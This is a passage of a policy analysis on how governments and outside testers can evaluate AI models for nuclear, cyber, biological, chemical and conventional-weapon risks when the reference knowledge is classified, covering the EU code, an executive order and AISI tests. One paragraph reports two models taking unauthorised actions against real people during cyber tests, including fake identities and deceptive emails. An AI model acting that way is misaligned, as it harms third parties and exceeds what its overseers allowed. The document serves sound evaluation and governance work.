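Some states without nuclear weapons have relevant secret knowledge of their own. Urenco, for example, enriches uranium for power stations at plants in Germany and the Netherlands. Subject to their secrecy rules, specialists there could judge some of a model's answers about enrichment that outsiders couldn't. They still wouldn't have test results showing whether a bomb design worked.

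A foreign government may be better placed than NNSA to assess the risks of theft and sabotage at its own sites. The Frontier Model Forum notes that whether information about a site's security is classified depends on the country and the facility. Dutch regulators, for example, know how Dutch sites are guarded and can use that knowledge to design a realistic test, while American assessors would have to ask them for it.

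### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how a company can meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes the code as voluntary and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

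According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code specifies four risks that signatories must always assess. The relevant one is that a model could help cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack or accident, by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by greatly increasing the harm they could do. The wording covers the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials", so it applies to theft of material as well as bomb design.

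Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions:

- The model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe.
- The company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

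The code is weak on nuclear risk because it treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category. A company could define its risk tiers with biological examples, hire biologists as its outside evaluators, and still claim to have covered all four. OpenAI's governance framework already comes close to this, since its middle tier mentions only biological and chemical threats. The AI Office, which oversees these rules, could fix this by asking for separate evidence on weapon design, theft and sabotage, and radiological devices.

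xAI didn't test Grok 4 for nuclear or radiological risk. Having signed the safety chapter, it would find it harder to justify the same omission for a later model that the code covers.

Europe has people outside weapons programmes who are qualified to mark answers about the security of nuclear sites, though a company might reasonably say that no one outside those programmes is qualified to mark bomb designs. Contributors to VCDNP (2025), a publication on AI and nuclear security from the Vienna centre that held workshops with the Frontier Model Forum, included an AI safety researcher and a former scientific secretary to an international committee on nuclear security guidance. Together, people with such backgrounds have much of the expertise that the code requires.

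The code should also let European universities run better tests than they can with an ordinary chatbot. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The main exception is for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

### When the evidence is classified in the United States

The code's examples of testing methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", presumably unclassified tests that stand in for secret ones. Passing a proxy test doesn't show whether the model would pass the real one.

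Before releasing a model, a company must normally send the AI Office a detailed report. The company may remove information only where national security laws that apply to it require this. If NNSA tested the model, the company could probably supply some of the evidence, but not the parts most needed to check the marks.

| What the report should contain | What a developer could supply about a classified test |
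|---|---|
| How evaluators ran and scored the test | An outline, if US officials approve it |
| All relevant results | An overall result at most, if officials share it and let the developer pass it on |
| At least five random samples of questions and answers | Probably none on weapon design |
| The evaluators' access, time and other resources | Potentially most of this, since much of it concerns the model |
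| Outside evaluators' reports | Only what confidentiality rules allow |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Unclassified tests, safeguards and physical obstacles |

A company willing to share everything might still have very little to send. Anthropic received only high-level metrics and guidance from NNSA, so it may never have seen the questions or the marked answers. European officials can't get evidence that Anthropic doesn't have by asking it to redact less of its report.

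Details of NNSA's access to a model would still be useful. If NNSA agreed, the AI Office could learn which version NNSA tested, for how long, and whether the safeguards were on. The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for designing, running and analysing a test for most risks and methods. European officials could recognise, without learning anything about weapons, that a verdict based on two days with a version that refuses dangerous questions deserves little weight.

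### How much trust an American verdict deserves

Regulators in states without nuclear weapons largely have to rely on NNSA to judge weapon designs, because they can't read the design records and the treaty prevents the obvious remedy. But they can do so only if NNSA has reached a verdict and the United States shares it. The only well-documented case is NNSA's work with Anthropic, which may have ended.

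The value of a reassuring verdict also depends on how often a dangerous model would receive one. Let $d$ be the regulator's estimate, before hearing from NNSA, of the chance that a model gives dangerous design help. Let $m$ be the chance of hearing "no concern" about a dangerous model, and $c$ the chance of hearing it about a harmless one. After a verdict of "no concern", the chance that the model is dangerous is

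$$P = \frac{dm}{dm + (1-d)c}$$

Suppose that $d$ is 20% and $c$ is 90%. The reassuring verdict lowers the chance of danger to about 3% if $m$ is 10%, but only to about 12% if $m$ is 50%. If $m$ is 90%, the chance stays at 20% and the verdict is worthless. These numbers are invented, but a real regulator would have trouble choosing better ones. $m$ includes mistakes by NNSA's markers and cases in which officials withhold a warning, perhaps because it is classified. Published error rates would help a regulator estimate how often the markers make mistakes, but not how often officials withhold warnings.

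Supporters of local testing argue that regulators can learn enough without the verdict. They are right about radiological devices, and largely right about theft and sabotage, where foreign assessors may even have better information. Local tests can also lower $d$ for a weak model. If a model fails textbook physics and the regulator puts $d$ at 1%, the chance of danger is only about 0.6% even after an unreliable verdict, with $m$ at 50%. The tests don't lower $d$ for strong models, which pass them.

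Joint tests could help, and existing agreements between AI institutes make it easier to share AI skills and models. AISI and its American counterpart agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and exchange staff, and in May 2026 AISI announced an agreement to share research findings with Australia's institute. These agreements don't provide a right to Restricted Data, so for weapon design the practical route is for NNSA and AWE to grade answers separately and give other allies a short joint verdict.

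The AI Office could also ask France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, for an opinion. That would make Europe less dependent on the US government, although other members would have to trust the French government instead. France also has a commercial interest, because the French company Mistral competes with the American developers.

The code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, so the AI Office can press for strong safeguards on weapon design even when nobody will tell it whether a model's answers are right. Such safeguards would hinder little legitimate work. Foreign regulators therefore need an American assessment more to decide that a model can go without safeguards than to press for them.

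### Models that anyone can download

Foreign assessors have much more freedom with open-weight models than with closed ones, including open-weight models made outside the United States. Any government with enough computing power can download one, train it not to refuse and run it on a private network, without asking the developer or revealing its questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers some open models as well as closed ones. A nuclear-armed state can also check the model's answers about weapon design against its own records.

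This independence is useful because several important developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta in the United States, are not on the Commission's list of signatories to the EU code. All three have released downloadable models, which European officials can test even if the companies send them no voluntary report.

Tests by assessors in other countries usually come too late to prevent a model's release. If officials find that a model gives dangerous help, they can press the developer to withdraw it, but they can't recall copies already downloaded. They can also warn the operators of nuclear sites and hospitals, and improve security where the model seems most useful to an attacker.

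The finding would also affect how they assess closed models. Uplift depends on what someone could do without the model, including by downloading another one. If an open Chinese model already gives sound help with a step, an American model that gives the same help adds little. An assessor who compares the American model only with a search engine would overestimate its uplift.

Open models would also let allies learn how far to trust each other's ratings. NNSA, AWE and French specialists could each test the same model on their own systems, using their own secret questions, and share only a rating of low, medium or high concern. With only three possible ratings, agreement on one model would mean little, but repeated agreement on models of varying ability would give other governments more reason to rely on any one of these teams when it assessed a closed model alone.

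## Other risk domains where the reference knowledge is secret

Nuclear weapon design isn't the only subject in which governments know more than outside testers. Intelligence agencies know about cyber attacks that nobody has made public, and arms manufacturers hold secret designs for missiles and aircraft. Four questions help to show whether someone assessing AI models in another field faces the same problem as in nuclear weapon design:

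- Does a government alone hold the reference answers?
- Does the law bar other people from holding them?
- Is a practical trial impossible for outsiders?
- Does confirming an answer disclose a secret?

The most important factor is whether a tester can try a model's answer and see if it works. If so, it matters little who holds the documents. Whether confirming an answer reveals a secret mainly affects how much the assessor can publish, and therefore how easily others can check the work.

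| Domain | Government alone holds the answers? | Law bars others from holding them? | Trial impossible for outsiders? | Confirming discloses a secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Largely | Yes, on the born-secret reading | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced conventional weapons | Shared with contractors | Yes, for classified data | For most complete weapons | Often |
| Chemical weapons | Only for some production and delivery methods | Mostly no; the law restricts the chemicals | With real agents, for nearly everyone | Sometimes |
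| Biology | Only for some past weapons work | Mostly no | No, with harmless substitutes | Rarely |
| Cyber attacks | Only for some tools and undisclosed flaws | Only for classified data | No | Rarely |

### Executive Order 14409

The US government's most formal secret testing of AI models is for cyber attack capabilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

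The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share this work, and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testing centre CAISI, has only a consulting role.

A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory.

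Developers may not feel entirely free to decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. If developers do decline, or officials define covered models too narrowly, the review will miss dangerous models. Thirty days may also be too short to find the risks.

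Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but decided not to publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted one official as saying that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open-weight models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term.

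The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) said it was unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would be a serious matter for Britain's AISI, which tests American models before release.

### Criticism of the secret threshold

Critics of the order want different things. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable rules, as saying that a rulebook only companies can read "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute fears a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge. Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed.

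Some secrecy is easy to defend. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, quoted in IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, said the government has "unique visibility into security threats" and access to classified systems that companies lack. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

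She objects that nobody outside can find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Even a developer's staff may not learn the result if they lack clearances. The problem is worse because, as the Federation of American Scientists complains, the NSA both sets the standard and applies it.

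The reasons for hiding the test questions don't fully apply to the threshold, which Axios reports is also classified. Officials could describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to break into a medium-sized company's network without human help, and still not reveal any attack that the government can detect. A developer might then try to keep its model just below the threshold, but it could do the same after a private briefing, and outsiders wouldn't know where the threshold was.

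### Why outsiders can mark a cyber attack

Testers can tell without the NSA's help whether an attack on a test network worked. AISI builds imitation networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. In a range called The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected database on a simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and testers score a model by how many milestones it reaches.

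AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

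The newer version's better score on The Last Ones could be luck, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. Readers can calculate these ranges because AISI published the counts, but NNSA and Anthropic published nothing comparable about Claude's answers on weapon design.

The ranges are much easier to attack than real targets. They are small networks with no active defenders, the model starts with access to them, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

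Secret knowledge would help make cyber ranges more realistic. An intelligence agency knows how hostile states break into networks and may know which attacks defenders usually miss, and it could use that knowledge to design a range. The agency might have to keep the design secret, but anyone allowed to run the test could still see whether the model stole the data.

Governments also know of software flaws that they haven't disclosed. If a model finds one, a tester can confirm that the attack works by running it, without knowing whether the NSA had already found the flaw. A model's failure to find anything is harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find. Testers can avoid that problem by planting flaws in a test network, much as a university could plant weaknesses in an invented nuclear site.

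Practical trials can themselves be dangerous. Nolan reports that during AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails, against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety classifiers. Tighter network controls would reduce this danger, but making the results classified would not.

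### Biology and the trial with 153 novices

Biologists have published most of what an assessor needs to know, and independent groups can run trials. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

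The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus used in gene therapy. They got no instructions for the experiments and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors who didn't know which group a participant belonged to checked each result against a fixed criterion, such as whether enough cells had survived.

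The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes, the 95% range runs roughly from a loss of nine points to a gain of six.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, and as a group they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

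The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't greatly improve what novices could do in a laboratory, but only weak evidence against a modest benefit. Models have also improved a lot since then. The same method could work equally well for newer models, and repeating it wouldn't require a security clearance.

The laboratory work also showed that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong reagents. Because of this, people using the models asked for materials sooner than those without them but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Someone grading the advice on paper could have missed some of these errors, and an outsider has no laboratory for finding such mistakes in weapon design advice.

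AISI's own biology results look more alarming. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because writing a feasible plan is different from carrying it out. Assessing the risk of real attacks requires both kinds of evidence.

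### What remains secret in biology

Governments may know which groups want biological weapons, which pathogens they have chosen and where they have failed. They also hold secret records from past weapons programmes. Without this information, an assessor may test whether a model can help with a pathogen that no attacker would use, or misjudge how close a hostile state already is to a weapon. Anthropic had this difficulty when it tried to rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 could seriously help a state. The missing information affects which scenarios and thresholds an assessor chooses, but it matters little for judging laboratory results, such as whether a cell culture survived.

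Biologists also withhold details that no secrecy law covers. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board had no power to stop publication. It changed its advice in March 2012, after the researchers revised their papers, and the journals published them. The Dutch government insisted that one of the teams needed an export licence before submitting its paper.

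AI testers have reason to keep some questions and protocols private, because a good protocol can help an attacker even if it is unclassified. However, they can usually let another trusted laboratory check their work without asking a government to declassify anything. An NNSA specialist could not send a weapon design answer to a university for checking in the same way.

### Chemical weapons

Most of the relevant chemistry is in the open literature, and specialists can use it to judge much of a model's advice, as experts in the Amazon study did. AISI has also compared models with experts who have doctorates or equivalent experience and who scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. Models had far surpassed them in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry.

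A practical trial is harder because the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts the chemicals themselves. States may keep strictly limited amounts of the most dangerous ones for research, medicine and protection. A university can't ask volunteers to make a nerve agent with a chatbot's help. It can test general laboratory skills with harmless substitutes, but the results may not apply to the real agent. Someone with a security clearance would still need separate permission to handle the chemical.

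State defence laboratories have that permission. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, also has a network of designated laboratories that analyse samples from its inspections. To earn this status, a laboratory must repeatedly identify chemicals in test samples without being told what they contain. The procedure resembles mixing planted answers with a model's own. Laboratories in many countries take part, so the organisation doesn't have to rely on any one government.

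Some of these laboratories would be good places to find assessors. Britain's is at Porton Down, part of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which AISI already names as a partner. But designation shows only that a laboratory can identify what is in a sample. Its staff might need other expertise to judge whether a beginner could follow a model's instructions, or whether a method would work at a larger scale. States that once had chemical weapons may still hold secret records about production, storage and delivery, and an outside chemist would be least reliable on those subjects.

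### Missile guidance, stealth and other conventional weapons

Textbooks cover the basic physics of guided missiles and stealth aircraft, but governments classify many measurements of how particular weapons perform. The contractors that build the weapons also hold these measurements. An AI company or a university without a suitable contract and cleared staff can't use them to grade a model's answers.

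The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a set of export controls, also restrict the sharing of technical data about weapons with foreigners, even if the data are unclassified and the foreigner works in the same office. The restrictions don't apply to public information or general scientific principles taught in universities, but an AI company might still need a licence before a team with foreign members could discuss a detailed answer from a model.

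American law doesn't treat conventional weapon designs as classified from the moment they're created. An engineer who works out a better missile guidance system from public sources hasn't automatically created classified information, although the government can impose secrecy if she applies for a patent. Outsiders can also test some components. For example, a university with the right equipment can measure how a shape reflects radar, even if it can't build and fly a combat aircraft.

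The early history of stealth shows how a model might help a weapons programme without revealing anything secret. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published work on how radar waves scatter from edges, and Lockheed engineers later used it in designing stealth aircraft. A model that pointed to an equally useful but neglected paper could save a weapons programme years of work. A grader without a security clearance could confirm that the paper existed but miss its importance.

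Public tests of models for this kind of help are hard to find. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and AISI's research agenda don't list conventional weapons among their main risk categories. The US TRAINS Taskforce includes conventional military capabilities in its remit, so officials may be testing for them in secret. Defence contractors may also test models on their own designs, but they would have little reason to publish the results.

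Developers have a reasonable case for giving these weapons a lower priority. A single missile usually kills far fewer people than a pandemic or a nuclear explosion could, and producing a modern missile takes factories and skilled engineers. The case is weaker for a state under sanctions that already has the factories and engineers but lacks a few pieces of technical knowledge, because it could gain a lot from a model that no developer had tested for that knowledge.

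### Which domains most resemble the nuclear case

Ranked from most to least like nuclear weapon design, the domains are:

1. advanced conventional weapons
2. chemical weapons
3. biology
4. cyber attacks.

The ranking of chemistry above biology is debatable, since outsiders can't freely experiment with the most dangerous pathogens either. Chemistry ranks higher because the trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much an outsider can learn from a safe substitute for a dangerous virus, and there is no equally good public example for chemical weapons. Cyber ranks last because testers can repeat an attack on a test network many times, while the biology trial took eight weeks.

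Given this ranking, it seems odd that the US government has created a formal classified benchmark for cyber attacks, the domain in which outsiders can most easily check an answer for themselves. Urgency partly explains the choice, because models were already finding serious software flaws, which was a reason to start testing quickly. But that doesn't show that officials need to keep the threshold or the overall results secret.

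Applying the nuclear approach everywhere would leave fewer people able to catch mistakes. Suppose each independent team has an even chance of noticing a serious flaw in a test. A single cleared team would miss it half the time, whereas four teams would all miss it only about 6% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the teams share blind spots, but outside teams are less likely to share them than people from one agency.

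Openness also seems to be shrinking beyond the order itself. CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so the reasons for this are unclear. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. In cyber security and biology, a halt to publication removes information that outsiders could have used to repeat or challenge a test.

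Secrecy can also give developers an excuse to do little testing. A company might say that only the government can judge biological or cyber risks, and wait for a classified assessment. That would be a poor excuse in either field, because the company can test for cyber risks on imitation networks and for biological risks by paying for a laboratory trial.

Congress may have to decide how far to extend the nuclear approach to other risks. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. The department guards nuclear weapon secrets but also does a lot of open science, so its reviews need not all be secret. Congress could require it to publish its methods and overall scores wherever outsiders can run a similar trial,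 and let it classify results only where they could reveal a specific secret.
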